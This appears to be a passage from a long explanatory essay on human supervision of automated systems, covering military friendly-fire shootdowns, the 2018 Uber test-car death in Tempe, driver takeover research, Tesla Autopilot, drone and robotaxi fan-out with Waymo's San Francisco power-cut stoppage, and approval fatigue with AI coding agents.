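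This suggests leaving ballistic missiles to the automatic mode and giving people more say over slower or more doubtful targets. This might have saved the Tornado's crew, but it would not have saved White, because the battery that killed him was firing at a track labelled a ballistic missile.

After the war, the Army changed its training to encourage crews to question the computer's classifications. It also tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in the van to a larger team at battalion level. But when it tested this arrangement and new software in 2006, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still far too common, according to Hawley. He attributes this partly to poorly prepared crews, so the test does not clearly show whether the larger team helped.

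### More people, the same mistake

The model for that team was the combat information centre on the US Navy's Aegis cruisers, where many people help the captain follow an air battle. On 22 December 2024 one of these cruisers, the USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to a carrier in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts the launches within about a minute of each other. The first missile destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet.

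The Navy's investigation, quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the captain had lost situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The ship's IFF was faulty, and so was the data link that should have shown where friendly aircraft were. The shift that had just taken over did not know about the IFF fault (The Washington Times, 2025) because, like the second mate on the cruise ship, it had not been told. The crew also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

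Boredom is unlikely to explain this shootdown, because the carrier group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones during the attack, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The captain also had real control. He made the decision himself, and investigators judged it wrong based on the information available to him, which included several signs that the jets were friendly. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had far less information.

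Working IFF would probably have prevented the Gettysburg shootdown, and the British inquiry concluded that it would have prevented the shootdown of the Tornado. IFF would not have helped White if Hawley is right that his aircraft never appeared on the screen.

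## The supervised car: Uber's test vehicle in Tempe and driver assistance since

The Patriot crews had a symbol on a screen to show that something needed a decision, but a person supervising a self-driving car may get no signal, because the car can fail by continuing to drive when it should stop. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator was sitting behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs and a camera that faced the operator.

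### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator had to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and note unusual events on a tablet. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

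| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; software classified her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed to be stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
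| 2.6 | Bicycle, soon expected to continue along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; began a one-second pause on braking | |
| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Pause ended; sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer, which switched the software off |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed from about 45 mph only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

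The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her steadily crossing the road. The software also predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes, and its designers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet the company trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

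Uber added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a hazard required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), the software waited so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert her when the pause began. If the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. It would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

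A rough calculation shows what the pause may have cost. The distance a car needs to stop is *v*² / 2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was moving at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. At Uber's limit it needed

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

The police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which shortens the stopping distance to about 21 metres. Judging by the logged speeds, about 22 metres remained. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Braking would also have given her more time to get out of the way.

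Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But in a British research centre's track test, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

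### One operator instead of two

Uber's choices about braking made sense only if somebody was watching the road. The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, for up to 6.9 seconds at a time. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no alerts or input at that time.

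The NTSB called this a typical effect of complacency. The word fits better here than it did for Parasuraman's volunteers, who were busy with other assigned tasks, because the operator had no competing task in those seconds. But having little to do may only have made her phone more tempting, since people also look at their phones when they are doing the driving.

Until autumn 2017 Uber had put two people in each car. One sat ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a simpler tablet, the company gave both tasks to one operator, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change added to the operator's work and removed a safeguard. A colleague in the passenger seat might have spotted Herzberg, and would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television.

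The company also had a camera in each car, but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had received an award for her overall performance in late 2017. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time, removed the pause on braking and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

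The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Only the operator was prosecuted. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

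### Noticing a failure and answering an alarm

SAE International, a standards body, divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over without warning from the car. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, and the car issues a *takeover request* when the driver has to take over. Uber was trying to build a car that needed no driver, but the operator testing it had essentially the same job as a Level 2 driver.

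The main difficulty at Level 2 is noticing that the car is not going to react. Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second. If it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it has to start about 67 metres before the line. Braking as hard as possible, at 9 m/s², it can wait until about 22 metres. A supervising driver cannot tell that anything is wrong until the car passes the first point, and must brake before the second. They have

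(67 − 22) / 20 ≈ 2.2 seconds

to realise that the car is not slowing and press the pedal. Someone driving the car themselves would have started braking at 67 metres, or earlier. To get that margin back, a supervisor would have to intervene before knowing whether the car needed help, and would often do so unnecessarily.

When a Level 3 car needs the driver to take over, it sounds an alarm, but the driver may have been reading for half an hour. They have to put down whatever they are holding, find the wheel and pedals, and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives them at least ten seconds to do this before the car starts slowing to a stop.

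About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Later on the same trip, she missed a failure that triggered no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a takeover request or a critical event and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in that time.

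The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is probably a poor measure of how fast they could have reacted. In experiments that compared a long time limit with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Fast takeovers may involve dangerously hard braking or steering.

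Holding a phone or tablet made people slower. The direct comparisons put the delay at 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model of the logarithm of takeover time, in which a handheld device adds 0.231. This multiplies the expected time by

e^0.231 ≈ 1.26,

which raises a typical 2.15 seconds to 2.71. The two estimates of the delay differ by a factor of more than two, so its direction is more certain than its size. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a mounted screen, added only about 0.3 seconds in the direct comparisons. A good part of the delay may simply be the time it takes to put something down and reach for the wheel.

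Within an experiment, people took over about a second faster the second time. This suggests that real takeovers are slower than the published averages, since many of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, while a driver on the road may go months between emergencies. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and their averages left out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes come from the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot show how much time would be safe.

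The averages help to judge the NTSB's view that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The investigators calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. But the car was then still leaving a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. Once the road straightened, she had 1.9 seconds left to start braking and still stop. The average Level 2 takeover time in the meta-analysis was 2.14 seconds, so an attentive operator might have braked slightly too late to stop but early enough to hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

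### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Making drivers watch the road does not always prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all from the carmaker Volvo, describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed into an obstacle while looking at it.

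*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up for those 76 people. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. For half an hour the car followed another at up to 70 km/h around a track near Gothenburg. The researchers had told all the participants to supervise the car and that it might not react to objects in the lane, and had explained this in detail to 60 of them in a classroom. A test leader in the back watched each driver's eyes and triggered a warning after long or repeated glances away.

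Then the car came over a crest, and the obstacle, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, was briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the obstacle was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Some drivers hit the obstacle without touching the wheel. The researchers had required 30 of the 76 drivers to keep their hands on it throughout, but those 30 responded no earlier than the rest and crashed about as often. Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. This is closer to automation bias than to complacency, because the drivers were looking at the obstacle.

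Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust afterwards. Someone who has just hit a bag without braking may well conclude that they trusted the car. People may also have been slower to intervene on a closed track, with a professional driver behind them and a soft obstacle ahead, than they would be on a motorway.

Although these drivers had their eyes on the obstacle, Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis in which 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. So a warning system might pick out many of the drivers at risk, even if making them look up at the last moment is not enough.

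A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, supports the same conclusion. It found no consistent difference between manual and Level 2 driving in how soon drivers looked at a hazard, but with Level 2 automation they acted later and closer to a collision. Most people driving manually had acted before the hazard fully developed. Warnings seem to help considerably. In another test-track experiment, every driver who received a takeover request before a road-work zone came into view switched off the automation in good time, and none crashed.

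### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta

Some Tesla owners could compare a dependable system with an unreliable one in the same car. Tesla intended Autopilot mainly for highways, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which it began releasing to selected drivers in 2020, extended automation to city streets. Both were Level 2 systems. Tesla warned FSD Beta users that the software might "do the wrong thing at the worst time".

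For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users in the first half of 2022, about four-fifths of whom had both systems. Seventy-three said Autopilot reduced their workload, and 25 said FSD Beta increased it. One user counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip to work, about four per mile. Others compared using FSD Beta to babysitting, and some switched it off when they wanted to relax.

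Drivers watched the road less with Autopilot, the easier system. Forty-six people described the risk of no longer monitoring it properly. One said he had gone 44 miles on a freeway without looking up, and another worked on a laptop until a police officer stopped him for speeding through a small town. Fifteen described letting their minds wander or nodding off. People described having to stay alert with FSD Beta, and 31 said that having to supervise it constantly left them better prepared to take over than they were with Autopilot. This resembles Parasuraman's finding that people catch more failures when a machine's reliability varies.

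An improvement in automation can take a driver from too much work to too little, and the period in between may feel the safest. The drivers who complained about FSD Beta in 2022 were doing roughly what a supervisor is supposed to do. As a system like this improves, drivers have less reason to keep doing that, even if its remaining mistakes are just as dangerous.

The interviews can't establish how large this effect is. City streets are more demanding than highways whoever is driving, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the system's quality from the effect of the road. Most participants were male enthusiasts whom the researchers found through online forums. They answered open questions with whatever came to mind, so the number who mentioned a behaviour doesn't measure how common it is. Forty-seven people also said Autopilot made them more aware of the traffic, because they no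 longer had to concentrate on keeping the car in its lane. One man who read emails while using Autopilot said he used to read the Wall Street Journal on his phone while driving a Honda Civic.

### Checking hands and eyes

Autopilot originally checked for attention by sensing whether the driver applied a small force to the steering wheel. Some of Nordhoff's interviewees hung weights on the wheel to supply that force. One admitted nodding off without the car detecting it, because his hands were still resting on the wheel. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool and measures something closer to attention. But a person can look at the road while thinking about work, and Victor's experiment shows that they can look straight at an obstacle without realising they need to act.

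The car also needs a safe way to respond when it detects that the driver is inattentive. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports an interview with a user who forgot to nudge the wheel during a phone call. The car beeped and then "kick[ed] you out". Switching off punishes the driver, but it also forces them to take over just after the car has detected that they are inattentive. Slowing down and stopping would be safer in many places, though probably not in the fast lane of a busy motorway.

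In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 poor and none good. The ratings covered only the design of the safeguards, and there is still little direct evidence on how many crashes they prevent. That year the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also began investigating Ford's BlueCruise after two fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. Two crashes are too few to show whether the camera works, but they resemble the situation in Victor's experiment.

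Rules on driver assistance have traditionally focused on whether drivers' hands are on the wheel. When Pipkorn and colleagues wrote, European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an audible one after 30, while most US states did not specifically forbid hands-off driving. Britain approved BlueCruise for hands-free use on motorways in 2023, on condition that the driver keeps watching the road. The test-track results give some support to this shift from checking hands to checking eyes, since holding the wheel did not help people respond, but they give less reason to think that checking the eyes will be enough.

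### Investigations, a verdict and the safety figures

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's safeguards might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings. In April 2024, after updated cars had crashed, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

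Later investigations have looked more at the driving itself. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, into reports of cars running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), reposted from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes the car had entered a junction on a red light. The 58 reports amount to about one for every 50,000 cars, but nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how often a driver braked in time to prevent one.

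In June 2026 the regulator opened a special investigation after a Tesla hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) says the car was using an automated driving feature, and TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies the same. He may be right, but he has an obvious reason to blame the car, and only the vehicle's data can show for certain what it was doing.

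In a civil case in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a 2019 crash between the driver and Tesla. The driver was using Autopilot and had his foot on the accelerator when he reached for a dropped phone, ran through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The jury held him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. It had won two earlier trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, so the Miami verdict does not establish a settled rule.

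Tesla argues that its systems make driving safer. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it and about one per 702,000 miles for all US drivers. By these figures, Teslas using Autopilot crash about one-ninth as often per mile as the national average.

Critics object that the three groups drive on different roads. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets. As a made-up example, suppose ordinary drivers crash once every 3 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles in town. If they drive equally far on each, their overall rate is one crash per 857,000 miles. A system used only on highways would then appear three and a half times as safe, even if it made no difference to safety. Teslas are also newer than the average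 car, and their owners may differ from other drivers in age and income. Drivers probably also switch Autopilot off in bad weather or confusing traffic, so some of the most dangerous miles are counted as miles driven without Autopilot. Tesla does count a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a last-second takeover does not remove it from the Autopilot total.

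These objections do not show that Autopilot is dangerous. A fair test would compare similar cars and drivers on the same roads in the same conditions, which Tesla's published totals do not allow. Even that test would measure the car and its driver together. A system could have a good record because it drives well or because its users correct it often enough. As the system improves, they may correct it less.

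## One supervisor for many vehicles: drones and robotaxis

The operator in Tempe had one car to watch and almost nothing to do. A company can fill that idle time by having one operator supervise several vehicles and help whichever one is in difficulty while the rest run by themselves. This works well as long as the vehicles need help at different times. But a storm, a software fault or a power cut can affect them all together, and an operator looking after 40 vehicles then has to deal with all 40 at once.

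### How many vehicles one person can serve

Engineers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle the *fan-out*. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) gives a formula for it, originally meant for robots on the ground:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

NT, the neglect time, is how long a vehicle can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to put it right. If a drone can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten drones.

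That operator never has a free moment, and the calculation holds only if the drones need attention one at a time. If all ten need it at once, the last one waits nine minutes. People also become less efficient when they are busy. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found that vehicles waited longer when their operators had more to do, and their simulation matched real results better once it included this effect.

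An operator who has to keep watching can supervise far fewer vehicles. Researchers at Coventry University found that one person could remotely supervise five self-driving vehicles without being overwhelmed.

### Four drones and four hours

Mary Cummings, one of the researchers behind the waiting-time study, ran a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that also studied operators with little to do. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), by one of her students, analysed 30 people who each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned their own routes as they searched a map for targets. The operators labelled each target as friendly, hostile or unknown, approved missile launches, and could add areas to search. Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group, the software prompted them to review a new plan.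 There were only four targets, and one became detectable at the start of each hour. The operators sat three to a room, with snacks, magazines, the internet and each other for distraction.

The required work took 1.87 per cent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. People kept themselves busy for 11.4 per cent of the time, or about 27 minutes, mostly by adding searches and making unrequested changes to plans. The total was about the same however often the software prompted them.

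Hart used video recordings to classify what people were paying attention to. On average, they spent 34 per cent of the session focused on the simulation, 22 per cent watching it while doing something else, and 44 per cent not looking at it. Focused attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. People who focused more tended to do better, though the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

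The best performer was a 19-year-old student who focused on the simulation for 75 per cent of the session. The man who came second scored only 1 per cent lower, although he spent about two hours arguing about politics with someone else in the room. He turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour, and Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, suggest that operators can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. One man, whom the researchers picked out after seeing the scores, is weak evidence for this. His strategy also suited the task. A glance every minute or two was enough because a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, whereas a driver supervising a car that fails to brake has about two seconds to react.

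The laboratory then tried to prompt this kind of switching with chimes. In Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues' *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, nine MIT students each did one four-hour session with the chimes and one without. The chimes did not improve performance, and some students found them confusing because they were already paying attention. Only the most distracted student seemed to benefit. The group was distracted for just 12 per cent of the time, compared with Hart's 44 per cent, so the amount of distraction during quiet work varies.

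Hart also compared her results with those of an earlier experiment on the same simulator, in which operators were busier, working for 30 to 70 per cent of the time. More than a third of Hart's participants destroyed every hostile target, and five destroyed none. In the earlier experiment, everyone destroyed at least one target but nobody destroyed them all. She concludes that low workload does not necessarily harm performance. The comparison is loose, though, because the earlier sessions lasted ten minutes and had five hostile targets, while hers lasted four hours and had two, and it is easier to destroy all or none of two targets than of five.

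Because the operators had one new target an hour, they never faced a sudden rush of work. The experiment tests underload but does not show how well a distracted person would cope if all four vehicles needed help at once.

### How remote assistance works

Robotaxi companies have gone far beyond four vehicles per person. Waymo, the largest American operator, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In ambiguous situations, the software sends a staff member a question and can use or reject the answer. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph but had done so only in training.

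This arrangement avoids the vigilance problem, at least for the remote staff, because they don't have to notice when a car needs help. The car sends them a request. But they haven't seen what led up to the request, so they have to work out the situation from scratch each time, and they can get it wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

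As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, or one person for about 43 vehicles, the latest ratio the company has disclosed. There are fewer cars on the road per person, because some of the fleet is always charging or parked.

The ratio does not show how busy the staff are, and all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo has seventy people on duty around the clock, who provide 70 × 168 × 60 = 705,600 minutes of work a week, and it gives over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the staff were never idle, they could spend an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each ride. That is too little time for them to be driving the cars remotely, but they could be answering questions only rarely or on nearly every trip.

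### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the reply.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some traffic lights were out from about noon and that its cars at first handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some waiting cars stood still at intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

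Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority's summary of a later hearing, says people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the cars could handle such intersections. The trouble came from the minority of crossings where they waited for a person.

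*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a transit vehicle for 41. At 5:43 p.m. dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services because a car was blocking a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Ten minutes later they were still on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor had meanwhile texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the same car.

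Cars were queuing for remote staff while dispatchers queued for someone to move the cars. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, and one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city had a smaller problem of this kind in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

Some cars stopped for reasons other than overloaded staff. Well before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo out of their way. Waymo also says its 1,593 stops include cars that were just stuck in traffic. But the company itself attributes many of the delays at dark traffic lights to the backlog of requests, and it had little reason to invent that explanation.

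Each staff member could answer only one request at a time and could not reduce the number of requests. Managers could take the cars off the road, but a car returning to its depot might still have to cross dark intersections. Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that this is hard to fix if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

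### How a queue can stop a fleet

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a thousand cars each need help once every two hours. That makes 1,000 / 120, or about 8.3 requests a minute. Each answer takes one minute, so about 8.3 people are busy at any moment. With 20 on duty, they are busy

8.3 / 20 ≈ 42 per cent

of the time, and a car rarely has to wait.

Now the lights go out, and every moving car needs help after five minutes of driving, on average. A thousand moving cars would send 1,000 / 5 = 200 requests a minute, but 20 people can answer only 20. The queue grows, though not for ever, because a car that is waiting does not send new requests. It stops growing when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

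moving cars / 5 = 20, so moving cars = 100.

Of the other 900 cars, 20 are getting an answer and 880 are waiting. The staff answer 20 a minute, so a car that joins the queue waits 880 / 20 = 44 minutes. It then drives for about five minutes and stops again.

The fan-out formula gives the same result. A car that can run for five minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of six, so 20 people can serve 120 cars, and the remaining 880 have to wait. Before the power cut, the fan-out was 121, so the same 20 people could in theory have served more than 2,000 cars.

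More than 160 cars stop in the first minute, and after about four minutes half the fleet is standing still. Requests start arriving at 24 times their normal rate, but the staff can answer only 2.4 times as many as usual.

San Francisco was less extreme than the example, because Waymo's cars crossed most dark traffic lights without waiting long. The company has not published how many requests it received or how long it took to answer them. The example shows how a small staff can be more than enough on one day and far too small on another, but it is not an estimate of what happened in December.

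### The stoppages of July and November 2026

Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city's celebrations. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the mayor's letter to the state, which says the cars struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and were stuck in traffic lanes by the end of the fireworks. The letter also mentions reports that the overrides public safety workers use to move a car did not work as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

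Neither account mentions a backlog of requests. Remote staff may also have been overloaded, since cars stuck in a crowd might well send requests for help, but the evidence points to the crowds and traffic as the cause. A passer-by cannot tell whether a stalled car is waiting for an answer, boxed in or cut off from the network, so the stoppage in November 2026 should not count as a case of overloaded staff either without evidence that requests had piled up.

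### More staff, fewer requests or a safer stop

The Voice of San Francisco (2026) reports that city supervisor Bilal Mahmood said at the hearing in March 2026 that Waymo should expand its staff and be able to call on many more people in an emergency. In the invented example, doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 760 cars waiting, for 19 minutes each. To keep any car from waiting, the company would need about 167 people, because each car would need one minute of help in every six. On an ordinary day they would be busy 5 per cent of the time, even less than Hart's volunteers made themselves, so hiring enough people to prevent overload would leave them with too little to do the rest of the time.

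People on call avoid that cost, but they have to arrive in time. If they took 15 minutes to start work, about 850 of the thousand cars would already have stopped. In San Francisco, Waymo had much longer to respond, because lights had been out for hours before the surge. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the outage an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and the timeline partly supports his view. Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark lights, which should warn managers earlier.

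Reducing the number of requests helps more. In the example, 20 people could keep up if each car drove for at least 49 minutes between requests instead of five. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, and its product director told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that are out (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A person can then decide once for the whole area instead of answering hundreds of separate requests.

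The drawback is that nobody checks individual crossings. Waymo introduced the checks early on as a precaution, and it may be right that the cars no longer need them. But if a person would have caught a dangerous mistake at one dark traffic light in a thousand, removing the check from 7,000 crossings would let seven mistakes through. Waymo's records of how often staff answered "no" would help settle this, but the company has not published them.

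A slow answer does much less harm if the car can stop safely without help. Several companies told Markey that their cars are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if they cannot get a timely response. Waiting at the kerb inconveniences the passenger, but it keeps the car out of intersections, where it could hold up an ambulance. However, 880 cars would each need a place to stop, and a car surrounded by traffic cannot reach one.

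Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). San Francisco's agencies have asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and to have companies rehearse them with the city. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address. An earthquake could cut the phone network as well as the power, and the cars then couldn't reach remote staff, however many were on duty. Firefighters would have to move the cars by hand, so the overrides that reportedly failed in July would matter more than the length of the queue for remote help.

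## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

Waymo's remote staff answer requests from cars they have not been watching. Programmers who use AI coding agents do something similar, but an agent can wait for an answer without blocking a street. A programmer can therefore take a minute or an hour over each decision, whereas a driver supervising a car may have two seconds to react. If programmers still approve dangerous actions, lack of time can't be the main reason unless they rush themselves.

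### Many small requests, then one large change

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it work on a computer. The programmer gives it a goal, such as fixing a bug in a payment page. The model picks a step, perhaps searching the project for the right file, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model finishes, it needs an answer from the programmer, or the programmer interrupts.

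Some of a coding agent's actions can do harm, such as deleting files, altering a live database or sending passwords to a stranger's server. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, therefore originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback, *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

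The quiet periods are usually short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was stopped by the user. But by early January 2026, one in a thousand stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes. Some people fill the time by watching videos or doing other work.

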